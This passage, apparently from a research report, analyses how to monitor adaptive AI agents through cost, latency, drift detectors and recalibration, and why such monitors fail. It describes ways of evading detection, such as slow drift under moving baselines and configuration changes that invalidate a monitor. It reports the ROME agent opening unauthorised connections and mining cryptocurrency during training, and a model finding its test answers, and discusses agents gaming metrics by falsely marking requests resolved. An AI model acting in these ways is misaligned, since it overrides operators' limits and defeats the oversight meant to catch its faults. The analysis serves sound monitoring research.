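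Agents' forecasts of their token use on each task may be too inaccurate to replace an average over all tasks as the baseline. Bai and colleagues asked agents to inspect a problem and predict how many tokens they would need to solve it. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, where 1 would be perfect, and every model underestimated. If an operator used these forecasts as the baseline, most runs would appear to have used too many tokens. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 also spent more than twice as much on the forecast as on the task, though GPT-5.2 spent less than 6%. Human experts' time estimates were also only a rough guide to token use. Of the problems they thought would take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

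High cost can be a sign of a hard problem or repeated work. All eight models generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. When one agent worked on the same problem several times, its more expensive runs involved more repeated reading and editing of the same files. But accuracy rose only modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off, so an expensive run was not clearly more likely to be wrong than a moderately expensive one.

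There is less evidence about latency. Kapoor and colleagues did not rely on their timing data because they ran many agents at once and providers' rate limits could have added delays. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues showing that reasoning that adjusts to the task can make latency more variable, which would make an adaptive agent harder to monitor by its speed. Cost and latency also depend partly on different things. According to Bai and colleagues, most of a coding agent's bill is for text it reads, whereas waiting time depends heavily on how much it writes and how busy the provider is. If cost rises while latency stays flat, the agent may be rereading a growing amount of material, whereas a rise in latency alone is more likely to come from the provider.

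### Whether more reasoning brings more accuracy

Evidence from 2025 gave operators little reason to assume that an agent's answers improve when it uses more reasoning. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, benchmark and agent design, and in 21 of them higher effort produced equal or lower accuracy. They say in their abstract that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, which is too strong because the 21 include ties. For Anthropic's models, "high" meant a budget of only 4,096 reasoning tokens, so the comparison did not test very long reasoning.

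Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one task, the model reads that someone has an apple and an orange, along with some irrelevant statements about probabilities, and must say how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it reasoned at length. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy was about 70% in its shortest answers and 30% in its longest. The researchers designed these tasks to provoke the effect and found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests.

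With newer models, more effort has usually raised average accuracy. *OpenVLHarness* (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna at five effort levels on 22 visual benchmarks, and raising the effort improved every method's average score. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), which tests how agents search for a working sequence of tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 both completed more tasks at higher effort.

Sun and colleagues also found that total scores often rose with effort, but the models failed some tasks they had solved at a lower level. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 at high effort and 73 at extra-high, gaining five tasks and losing eight. Each model attempted each task only once per level. When the researchers ran a different benchmark four times, such reversals occurred about as often as chance would predict. The losses may therefore be noise, but they still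 matter to a customer who gets only one run.

On tasks that a model solved at every effort level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, with no difference in the result. Turning reasoning off did not reliably save money. On tasks it solved at every setting, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 model calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, so running it without reasoning cost about 4.6 times as much. An operator who sees a bill like this might suspect a loop or theft when someone has turned reasoning off to save money.

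An adaptive agent can produce large jumps in cost by design. Sun and colleagues tested a rule that starts at the lowest reasoning effort and moves to the highest only if an external check finds the answer wrong. Compared with always using the highest effort, the rule raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%. Part of the gain comes from the second attempt, which would help even if effort made no difference. Under this rule, an expensive run means that the first answer failed the check, so a monitor that treated every expensive run as a fault would repeatedly raise false alarms.

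### How many alarms are real

Suppose that 10 of the support agent's 10,000 daily runs hide a serious fault. The company installs an alarm for unusual cost, which catches half of the faulty runs and also goes off on 5% of the sound ones. That may sound fairly accurate, but the 9,990 sound runs produce about 500 false alarms, compared with five real ones. The probability that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.001}{0.5 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 0.01.$$

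About five of the 505 alarms in a day are real, or one in a hundred. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take 42 hours. The same arithmetic applies to automatic anomaly detectors, however they decide what counts as unusual.

Faults are so rare that even a small error rate among sound runs produces far more false alarms than real ones. The company could raise the threshold to get fewer alarms, but because normal costs vary so much, it would probably miss more faults too. The absence of an alarm isn't very reassuring either, since five of the roughly 9,500 runs without one are faulty. It lowers the chance that a run is faulty only from 0.1% to about 0.05%.

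A second signal can help a great deal if it is independent of the first, meaning that among sound runs the second alarm is no more likely to go off when the first has, and the same is true among faulty runs. Suppose the second alarm is exactly as good as the first. On an average day, 2.5 faulty runs and 25 sound ones set off both alarms, so about one double alarm in 11 comes from a faulty run. A reviewer who examines only double alarms has fewer than 30 runs to check but misses 7.5 of the 10 faults. Reviewing every run that sets off either alarm would catch 7.5 faults, but the reviewer would have to examine about 980 runs.

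Cost and latency are unlikely to provide independent evidence of a fault, because a run that produces many tokens tends to be both expensive and slow. Suppose the cost alarm goes off on five faulty runs and 500 sound ones, and the latency alarm goes off on 80% of each group. Both alarms then go off on four faulty runs and 400 sound ones, so only about 1% of the runs that set off both are faulty, the same proportion as with the cost alarm alone.

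The company would do better with a signal that almost never appears in sound runs. Suppose it also monitors network traffic, and 3 of the 10 faulty runs include an attempt to reach a forbidden address, but only one sound run in 10,000 does. It would then get about four alarms a day, three of them real. This alarm would miss any fault that involves no forbidden connection, such as a wrong answer about a fraudulent charge, so the company would still have to check answers.

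### The ROME incident

*Let It Flow* (2025), by the developers of the open-source agent model ROME, describes a case in which a network alarm was the first sign of trouble. They were still training ROME by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training software adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. ROME was therefore not an adaptive agent managing its own budget in live use.

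Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach parts of the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs. When they compared the firewall's timestamps with their own telemetry and the training traces, they found that the traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. They could see in the logs that the agent had started the actions that led to the traffic. It had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine and diverted some of the team's graphics processors to mining. Neither action was part of its tasks or needed to complete them.

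The developers write that their first signal came from security telemetry, not from training curves, the graphs of a model's progress during training. A plausible reason is that training scores depend on whether the agent completes its tasks, and an agent that mines cryptocurrency on the side can still complete them. A monitor based on accuracy alone could therefore have missed the mining.

The developers report that the mining inflated their operating costs, so cost should have been a better signal, but it was not what first alerted them either. Normal swings in processor demand may have made the extra use hard to notice. *Let It Flow* explains that demand peaked whenever an updated model started a new batch of tasks, then fell while a few slow runs finished, which could leave many processors underused. A spending limit might not have helped if the mining ran on processors the team had already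 paid for.

The firewall alarm showed that something on the servers was breaking the rules, but a human intruder could have caused the same traffic. The developers could attribute it to the agent only because they also had timestamped traces to match against the alarms. Their evidence that the agent initiated the connections is fairly strong, but their explanation, that the conduct was an "instrumental" side effect of training an agent to use tools, is more speculative.

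This is the developers' own account, and it gives no figures for the computing power diverted or the money lost, so readers cannot tell how large the change in cost was or whether a well-designed cost alarm would eventually have caught it.

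## Detecting abnormal runs when normal behaviour keeps changing

An adaptive agent's normal cost can change whenever the agent changes its configuration, so a cost alarm's baseline can quickly go out of date.

In its simplest form, a baseline consists of two numbers taken from a period when the system was working properly: the average $\mu$ of some measurement, and its standard deviation $\sigma$, which describes how far readings typically stray from that average. The operator can then express each new reading $x(t)$ as a number of standard deviations above or below normal:

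$$z(t) = \frac{x(t) - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose the support agent's daily bill averages $118, with a standard deviation of $4. A bill of $126 then gives $z = 2$.

Before runs can serve as a baseline for normal behaviour, someone has to decide which of them worked properly. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a review of how companies can operate AI agents, points out that an agent can complete a task and still give a wrong answer, for example because it has invented a fact. A company that counts every completed run as healthy may therefore include faulty runs in the baseline.

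### Adding up small deviations

An alarm that responds only to very unusual days can miss a small change that lasts for months. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a method that adds up small deviations until they amount to something. Known as the cumulative-sum detector, it keeps a running total that starts at zero:

$$S(t) = \max(0,\; S(t-1) + z(t) - k).$$

$S(t-1)$ carries forward the evidence from earlier days, and $z(t)$ adds today's deviation. The formula subtracts the constant $k$ each day as an allowance for ordinary variation, so that small random rises don't accumulate. Taking the maximum with zero keeps the total from going negative, so a long low-cost period can't cancel out a later rise. The alarm goes off when $S(t)$ reaches a threshold, and a second detector with the sign of $z$ reversed can detect falls.

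With $k = 0.5$ and a threshold of 5, a bill of $126 adds 1.5 to the total and a bill of $118 subtracts 0.5. If the average bill rises by one standard deviation and stays there, the total grows by about 0.5 a day and the alarm goes off after about ten days. An alarm that waits for a single bill three standard deviations above normal would take about 44 days on average. Each alarm would go off falsely less than once in two years if daily bills vary independently and follow a normal distribution.

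*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) reports that Page's method approaches the shortest delay any detector can achieve. It also reports that using a good score matters more than adding scores up. The paper's detector for invented passages in a model's answer reacted after 11 to 13 tokens, compared with 31 for a simple detector, but adding scores up accounted for only about a quarter of that improvement.

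Suppose the support agent's bill rises by 0.02 standard deviations a day, or eight cents. After 100 days it is $126, two standard deviations above normal. If we ignore random variation, the running total of a detector with a fixed baseline stays at zero for the first 25 days, because the deviation has not yet exceeded $k$. After another $n$ days the total is $0.01\,n(n+1)$, which passes 5 when $n = 22$, so the alarm goes off on day 47.

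A moving baseline recalculates the normal level from recent days. If it lags seven days behind the present, the deviation is always $0.02 \times 7 = 0.14$ standard deviations. That is well below $k$, so the total keeps falling back to zero, and the detector probably won't raise an alarm however far the bill rises.

The fixed baseline has the opposite weakness, since it would also raise an alarm if the bill had crept up because the company was gaining customers. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt found the same trade-off in simulated groups of agents in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Fixed baselines flagged legitimate learning, while moving baselines missed an agent if it turned hostile slowly enough. They conjecture that no monitor can avoid this trade-off.

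### When the mix of models changes

An adaptive agent can change its own cost, latency and accuracy a lot, even if the models it uses don't change. Suppose the support agent assigns its 10,000 daily requests to the two models at random, and raises the small model's share from 20% to 80%.

| | Small model gets 20% | Small model gets 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost per request | $0.082 | $0.028 |
| Overall accuracy | 95.6% | 94.6% |
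| Wrong answers to critical requests per day | 24 | 66 |

The daily bill falls from $820 to $280. Random assignment alone would move it by only about $4 from day to day, so a detector for falls in cost would go off at once. But both models cost the same as before, and the manager can't tell from the alarm alone that the mix has changed.

The loss of accuracy takes longer to notice. If the company checks 500 answers a day by hand, a drop of one percentage point is slightly more than one standard deviation of the daily estimate. The cumulative-sum detector would need about nine days to detect the drop. By then, the number of critical requests answered wrongly would be about 380 higher than under the old mix.

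A change in the mix of models can also hide a real fault. Suppose the small model starts producing needlessly long answers while its share of requests is growing, doubling its cost to $0.02 per request. The mean cost across both models still falls from $0.082 to $0.036, so a manager who watched only the mean would see a saving.

### A test on 2,823 agent runs

The most direct evidence on these problems comes from *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026), a single-author preprint from August 2026. Dubey collected 2,823 runs in 25 datasets, using three small open models (two Qwen and one Llama) and the commercial Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dubey reports in the introduction that 770 of these runs used real tools, but in a later section that all of them did, so it is unclear how realistic the runs were.

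The basic version of the monitor records 43 numbers from each step of a run. These summarise the text, measure how uncertain the model was about its words, and describe the action, including its type, duration, output length and any error. Later versions add features such as retries and whether a tool's result matches the query, but no version includes the price of the run.

The monitor learns only from healthy runs. It predicts each step from the steps before it and feeds the prediction error into cumulative-sum detectors, one for each group of measurements. The run's score is the largest of the running totals. Dubey sets the alarm threshold so that only a chosen share of healthy runs, such as 5%, would exceed it. Scoring a step takes about 200 microseconds, so the monitor can check every step. Using a second language model to do this could cost more than running the agent.

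To measure detection, Dubey deliberately introduced faults into runs. The results varied widely with the kind of fault and from one dataset to another.

| Introduced fault | Share of faulty runs detected |
|---|---|
| The agent repeats itself in a loop | 48% to 100% |
| Tool errors lead to further errors | 17% to 100% |
| The agent abruptly changes its goal | 66% to 86% in four of five datasets |
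| A tool returns malformed data | 5% to 50% |
| A search returns the wrong document | 0% to 20% |

Loops were easier to detect because they change how the agent behaves, whereas an agent may process a wrong document just as it would the right one. Features that compare a tool's result with the query raised detection of corrupted content from 28% to 59% overall. A well-formed but wrong number remained undetectable, and a plausible wrong answer about a fraudulent charge would be undetectable too.

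The cumulative-sum detectors also need time to build up a total. They did much better than a simpler method that judges each step separately when at least nine steps followed the fault, but only slightly better when three or fewer did. They still missed slow changes of goal. Dubey explains that each step of a slow drift is predictable from the one before, so there is little surprise to add up. The prediction in effect serves as a baseline that moves with the agent's behaviour.

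Dubey's results provide little evidence about latency as a signal, because timing depended so much on the machine that Dubey removed it from the final version. Measures of the model's uncertainty were unnecessary, since removing them from four datasets did not change how well the main monitor ranked runs.

### Failures that nobody introduced

The monitor did much worse on failures that arose on their own. Dubey ran 30 tasks at a high temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, and 11 of them failed. The agent stopped without finishing in seven, invented a count in three, and mixed up retrieved material in one. The monitor caught one of the three invented counts. It was no better than chance, and often worse, at telling the 11 failed runs from healthy ones.

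Eleven failures are too few for a reliable detection rate, and the high temperature may explain part of the result, since it was a configuration change. But when Dubey built a new baseline from runs at the same temperature, the monitor still raised alarms on 36% of the healthy runs. A check of about five lines of code, which tested only whether the last step contained an answer, flagged all seven unfinished runs with no false alarms.

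Dubey then compared the monitor with more checks of this kind. One adds up the figures the agent's tools returned and compares the sum with the total in the agent's answer. Another confirms that the agent made every tool call the task required. These checks are deterministic (the same run always gets the same verdict) and need no baseline or threshold.

| | Failures caught | False alarms on healthy runs |
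|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 |
| Checking the total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Checking the total and the required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |

This comparison favours the checks, because Dubey wrote them after looking at failures in the same runs. On 120 new runs, the checks caught 93% of failures, again with no false alarms among 64 healthy runs. Without any adjustment, they also caught all 110 failures by a Llama model, but that test included only 10 healthy runs, too few to tell much about false alarms. Dubey also used the checks to repair failed runs, by returning the agent to the last step at which it had gathered facts and telling it which check it had failed. Of these runs, 45% then succeeded, compared with 16% after a plain retry.

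The checks work so well partly because a programmer can specify in advance which tool calls a calculation needs and how to recompute its total. Most conversations with customers are harder to check.

### Moving a monitor to another model

Dubey's central result for adaptive agents comes from a test that changed the model being monitored. Dubey calibrated the monitor's baseline and threshold on healthy runs of Qwen2.5 7B, then applied the monitor to Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks, tools and introduced faults matched, so the model was the main difference.

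The preprint measures performance by AUROC, the probability that the monitor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen failed run than to a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The transferred monitor had an AUROC of 0.527 and raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After Dubey recalibrated it on healthy Llama runs, its AUROC rose to 0.885, so the Llama failures were not unusually hard to detect.

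No agent in the study chose its own model, so applying the results to adaptive agents is an inference. If an agent switches to a model for which nobody has calibrated the monitor, the alarms may become nearly meaningless just when the operator most needs to know whether the switch was safe. If the support agent moved its 9,800 routine requests a day to a new model and the 75% false alarm rate held, the company would get about 7,350 false alarms a day. Even a 5% rate overwhelmed reviewers when faults were rare. A switch in the middle of a run might be even harder to monitor, because the monitor would be predicting one model's steps from another's, but Dubey did not test that.

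Other experiments give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) had models track budgets and stocks through 100-turn conversations, and developed rules on GPT-4o-mini to detect planned changes in difficulty. Applied unchanged to other models, a cumulative-sum rule detected the change in 6 of 18 conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. These misses were partly due to a design flaw that prevented alarms before turn 40. A corrected version detected 14 of 18 changes with Llama, but also gave false alarms in 3 of the 12 conversations whose difficulty stayed the same. It had given no false alarms with GPT-4o-mini.

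Monitors that read a model's internal computations can have this problem too. In one test in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), moving the monitor to another model lowered its AUROC from 0.998 to 0.723, and calibration raised it only to 0.890.

A monitor can sometimes be reused on a new model. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) suggests that this is possible when the new model's behaviour stays close to the behaviour on which the monitor was calibrated, though the paper tracks models during extra training rather than in live use. An operator cannot know whether a new model meets this condition before observing it.

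### A small change that upset a monitor

Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2025) found in *LumiMAS* that a change much smaller than a new model could be enough. They built a monitor for groups of cooperating agents and tested it on seven applications. The monitor uses an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress and reconstruct records of normal runs. It treats a new run as abnormal when the network reconstructs its record badly.

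One version of LumiMAS mainly uses execution figures, including durations, token counts and tool failures, so it tests resource signals fairly directly. The table shows its results with GPT-4o mini.

| Failure | Detected | False alarms on normal runs |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious website sends the agent from link to link | 97% | 9% |
| The user's message contains malicious instructions | 83% | 40% |
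| The agent invents information | 64% | 13% |
| The agent gives a biased answer | 63% | 46% |
| Someone plants false information in the agent's database | 80% | 75% |

The website attack was meant to exhaust the system, so durations and token counts revealed it. The execution figures were almost useless for detecting planted information, because the monitor flagged normal runs nearly as often as corrupted ones. A version that analysed the agents' text did better, with 71% detected and 28% false alarms. Like Dubey, Solomon and colleagues found that measures of an agent's activity are better for detecting runaway work than false content.

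In a further test on a trip-planning application, rewording one agent's description without changing its meaning raised the monitor's false-alarm rate only from 25% to 27%. Giving the agents one additional tool, for checking the weather, raised it to 89%. An adaptive agent that adds a tool to its own configuration could therefore make such a monitor useless, even if the tool is harmless and the model stays the same.

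### Keeping a baseline for each configuration

The most obvious remedy is to compare each run only with earlier runs of the same configuration. With separate baselines for the large and small models, a change in the support agent's mix of models would cause no false alarms. The baselines would also show that the small model's cost had doubled, which the overall average hid.

But the two baselines would trigger no more alerts even as wrong answers to critical requests rose from 24 to 66 a day. The company would also have to monitor each model's share of the requests, because the shift in traffic caused the increase.

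A model's accuracy can also fall because the kind of request changes, even when the model itself does not. For example, a router that has been sending only routine requests to the small model might start sending it critical ones. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated a mild fall in quality confined to one topic. A monitor that tracked each topic separately detected the fall, but one that pooled all topics never detected it at any of three sampling rates.

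Every such division leaves less data for each baseline. Şenol calculated how large a fall from 80% accuracy an operator can detect by checking the last 20 answers in a conversation, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A single check has an 80% chance of detecting the fall only if it is at least 24 percentage points. Pooling six conversations reduces that minimum to about 10 points, and pooling 18 reduces it to about five.

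Setting alarm thresholds also requires data. To be 95% confident that an alarm goes off on fewer than 5% of healthy runs, a company has to observe 59 healthy runs in a row with no alarm. Nine models at five levels of reasoning effort make 45 configurations, even before counting different prompts and tools, so testing a threshold for each one would take 2,655 healthy runs. An agent that invents new configurations may use some of them only a few times, which is too few for this test.

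### Repeating a frozen set of tasks

When live figures change, the operator also needs to know whether the agent or the requests have changed. Running the agent on a fixed set of reference tasks can help to separate the two, because new customers and new kinds of request don't affect those tasks.

Li applied this idea to a related problem. Many companies use a language model to judge their product's answers, so a falling score may mean that the product has got worse or that the judge has become stricter. Li's method regularly gives the current judge a fixed set of items that people have already scored. Because these items never change, only a change in the judge can systematically shift the gap between its scores and the human ones.

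When Li replaced one Gemini model with another as judge, the method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. After a change to stricter scoring instructions, it was right in 110 of 120 runs. Li also tried the common practice of running a statistical test on recent scores every time a new one arrives. This gave a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed, because each test was another chance for a false alarm.

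The operator of an adaptive agent could run the reference tasks on each model separately to see whether a model had changed. The operator could also let the agent choose the model, as it does for customers, to see whether its choices had changed. In the mix example, each model's results would stay the same, but the agent's runs would cost less and be less accurate.

Fixed tests can be very cheap if they only need to show whether a model has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes prompts for which a model is about equally likely to give any of several answers, so that even a small change to the model shifts its answers. The researchers ran such prompts daily on 53 commercially available models for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. They estimate that hourly tests would cost about 52 cents per model per year. These tests don't show whether a model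 has become better or worse; to measure that, the operator needs tasks with known answers.

Reference tasks can also become outdated. If customers start reporting a new type of fraud, the agent's score on last year's fraud reports may stay high while its live answers get worse. The scores also stop being an independent check if the agent can use them to choose configurations.

### Recalibrating after each change

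Recalibration restored Dubey's monitor on the Llama model, and it takes little computing time. Fitting Dubey's monitor took 1.7 seconds, and training LumiMAS took a little over an hour on an ordinary processor. It is harder to get enough normal runs under the new configuration. Solomon and colleagues simulated more than 2,000 for each application. A support agent that revises its rules every night might never keep one set of rules long enough for people to check that many runs.

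Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that when a monitor detects a lasting change in a system's behaviour, operators may have to suspend the old guarantees and rebuild them. Until they finish, they have less protection than usual. If the agent allows them to delay the change, they could keep the old configuration in service while they collect test runs with the new one.

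New runs may also be a poor baseline for normal behaviour. In Şenol's conversations, accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions got no harder. The decline began so early that there was no healthy period to use as a baseline. Meanwhile, GPT-4o-mini's repeated answers became more alike, so an operator who took consistency as a sign of health would have been reassured. These models were older or smaller, but a monitor calibrated on any faulty system will treat that system's faults as normal.

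Repeated recalibration can also turn a fixed baseline into a moving one. If the support company recalibrated every week while its bill rose by 0.02 standard deviations a day, each new baseline would be only 0.14 standard deviations above the last. The company should keep the original baseline and have someone explain the total change since then before accepting a new one.

Deterministic checks don't depend on a baseline, so the company can use them while it collects its runs. The support agent's answer to a fraud report has no total to recompute, but a check could at least confirm that the agent looked up the customer's transactions before it replied.

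## How minimising cost can lower accuracy while the reported figures hold

Checking that the support agent looked up a customer's transactions protects only that step. If the agent has to keep its costs low, it can still save money on every unchecked step.

The bill and the accuracy score are both proxies, measured quantities that the system optimises in place of what the company wants. The company wants its customers to get correct answers, especially when someone may have robbed them, and it doesn't want to pay more than necessary. It can measure the provider's charges and the share of correct answers in a sample. These figures may match the company's aims quite well until an agent starts choosing configurations to improve them.

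### Four ways a proxy can fail

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a pattern in the data is likely to break down once policymakers try to use it to control the economy. This became known as Goodhart's law, a name people now apply to almost any target that goes wrong. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, and the support agent could run into all of them.

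Regressional Goodhart comes from measurement error. If a measurement $M$ is the goal $G$ plus random error, picking the option with the highest $M$ also favours options with a large positive error. Suppose the agent tries a different configuration each day and keeps the one with the lowest bill. It will tend to keep one that happened to get easy requests, and its next bill will probably be higher. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable whenever a measure is inexact.

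In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds over the usual range no longer holds outside it. The company might find that cutting the reasoning on fraud reports from 4,000 tokens to 2,000 doesn't affect accuracy. If the agent then cuts the reasoning to 200 tokens, it may not have room to compare the disputed charge with the customer's earlier purchases. The company's finding was correct, but it came only from much longer runs.

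Causal Goodhart occurs when people act on a correlation without knowing what produces it. The support agent's cheapest runs may also be its most accurate, because easy requests need few tokens and are hard to get wrong. A manager who limits every run to a few tokens to raise accuracy will reduce the cost of hard requests without making them easier. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the opposite mistake. Informative answers tend to be long, so a model that learns from an automatic scorer may write longer answers that are no better.

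In adversarial Goodhart, a second party with its own goals responds to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant include incentives in this category, citing a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that supposedly led people to breed them. If the company rewards the agent for a low cost per resolved request, the agent could mark difficult complaints as resolved after a quick, useless reply. Customers would write again, and each new message would count as another request resolved at low cost. An agent that is rewarded for the figure and able to influence it could do this without being hostile to customers.

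According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), the harm from optimising a measure depends on how large the gaps between the measure and the goal can get. If the gaps are normally distributed, very large ones almost never occur, and optimising the measure still helps, but by less than the figures suggest. If extreme gaps are common enough, the options with the highest scores can be worse than those with slightly lower scores. An agent that finds the answers to its test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on SWE-Bench Pro, could create an extreme gap, and a search that keeps the top scorer would favour that agent.

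### A theorem about incomplete objectives

A perfectly accurate measure can also do harm if it leaves out something important. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proved that, under certain conditions, a machine that keeps optimising such a measure eventually makes its user worse off without limit.

In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, $s_1, \dots, s_L$, and the person's utility $U(s)$ rises whenever any attribute rises. Limited resources impose a constraint $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute, so once all the resources are in use, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute $s_i$ has a minimum, $b_i$. The person gives a machine an objective that depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes, and the machine improves this objective gradually and indefinitely.

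Their first theorem is that if the process converges, every attribute omitted from the objective ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the objective, and get a better score, so it would not have finished optimising.

This outcome isn't always bad, since the gains might be worth more than the losses. The second theorem gives conditions under which the losses win. Pick any level of utility, however low. The machine will eventually push the person's utility down to that level or below it if two things are true:

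- Moving the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or makes the person's utility fall below any chosen level. (Formally, the set of feasible states with utility of at least $u$ is compact for every $u$.)
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The compactness condition holds, for example, when each attribute has diminishing returns on the resources it uses and some technical assumptions are met. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the condition is necessary. Without it, a machine can pursue some incomplete objective forever while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

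The model's original example is a system that recommends content, but the same formulas can describe the support agent. Suppose the company wants savings, speed, care with critical requests and clear explanations, and its utility is the sum of the four values. The squares of these values can add up to at most 100. The service starts with savings and speed at 2, and care and clarity at about 6.8, so utility is 17.6. The agent's objective includes only savings and speed. As the agent increases them, utility first rises, reaching 20 when all four values are 5. But the agent continues until savings and speed are at about 7.1 and care and clarity are at zero, their minimum in this example. Utility is then 14.1, lower than at the start, even though savings and speed improved throughout.

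A company could try to prevent this by listing everything it cares about. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the task to writing a contract that covers every eventuality, which economists consider impossible or too expensive in most cases. People sign incomplete contracts anyway, and often expect to renegotiate when they know more.

Real agents differ from the machine in the theorem in ways that mostly limit the damage. The machine can trade any attribute for any other in tiny amounts, whereas the support agent can only choose between two models, and the large one is better at both kinds of request. The machine also never stops optimising, but a company usually stops searching after a limited number of trials. The harm is also limited because even the small model gets 60% of critical requests right. Finally, a company can change the objective when it sees something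 going wrong.

The usual objective for an adaptive agent also includes an accuracy floor, but it omits whatever the accuracy score doesn't measure, such as how errors are distributed among customers or whether the agent still refuses dangerous requests.

A budget can make matters worse in a way the theorem doesn't cover. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) considers agents whose task ends when their resources run out, so later consequences don't count for them but still affect the people they work for. With two cents of its budget left, the support agent might best meet its own objective by guessing the answer to a fraud report, because an unfinished task counts for nothing and the customer's loss comes after the run ends.

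### What an average can hide

The support agent has two kinds of request, and its overall accuracy is a weighted average,

$$A = 0.98\,a_{\text{routine}} + 0.02\,a_{\text{critical}}.$$

Suppose the company tells the agent to find the cheapest configuration with an overall accuracy of at least 94%. The agent has three to choose from.

| | Cost per day | Overall accuracy | Wrong routine answers per day | Wrong critical answers per day |
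|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model for everything | $1,000 | 95.98% | 392 | 10 |
| Large model for critical requests only | $118 | 95.00% | 490 | 10 |
| Small model for everything | $100 | 94.30% | 490 | 80 |

All three meet the floor, so the agent chooses the small model for everything. If the company previously used only the large model, the agent can truthfully report that it has cut the bill by 90% and kept accuracy above 94%. But the number of customers who get a wrong answer to a critical request has risen from 10 to 80 a day. Sending critical requests to the large model would have prevented the increase for $18 a day.

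A floor on overall accuracy barely protects critical requests because there are so few of them. The small model's accuracy on them could fall to 45% before the overall figure dropped below 94%. If the company used the large model for routine requests, it could get every critical request wrong and still report overall accuracy of 94.08%.

The average can even improve when no answers get better. If routine requests doubled and critical ones stayed at 200, the small model's overall accuracy would rise from 94.3% to 94.6%, but it would still get 80 critical requests wrong each day.

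Testing on a small sample probably wouldn't expose the problem either. An evaluation set of 200 requests with the same mix as live traffic contains four critical ones. The small model has a 13% chance of getting all four right, and getting two wrong would lower the overall score by only one percentage point.

### Picking a lucky configuration

The accuracies in the table are the true ones, but a company only has estimates. Suppose the agent tries 50 configurations, each of which is truly 93% accurate, and tests each one on 200 tasks. Chance alone gives each score a standard error of

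$$\sqrt{\frac{0.93 \times 0.07}{200}} \approx 0.018,$$

or 1.8 percentage points. The largest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. The best of the 50 scores will therefore be about

$$0.93 + 2.25 \times 0.018 \approx 0.97.$$

An exact calculation, which treats the number of right answers as a whole number, gives 96.7%. The agent seems to have found an improvement of about four percentage points, although all 50 configurations are equally good. Combining a few models with several levels of reasoning effort can easily produce 50 configurations.

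An agent that minimises cost only needs a score that reaches the floor, which takes less luck. With a floor of 94%, all 50 configurations are too inaccurate, but about 18 will pass the test by chance. The agent will then pick the cheapest of those. The more configurations it tries, the more likely it is to find a very cheap one that passes by chance.

These figures assume that the errors are independent. If the configurations are all tested on the same tasks, they will probably fail many of the same hard ones, so their scores will differ less and the best score will be less inflated.

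Retesting the chosen configuration on 200 new tasks removes the bias and brings its expected score back to 93%. Testing each configuration on 2,000 tasks would also reduce the bias, with a best score of about 94.3%. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest kind to deal with, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. Someone who knows that configurations like these are usually about 93% accurate can mark down a score of 97% accordingly. The correction gives a more accurate estimate but doesn't show which configuration is best. New tasks also become less useful if the agent keeps reusing them. If it revises its configuration every night and tests each revision on the same 200 tasks, it has another chance each night to score well by luck.

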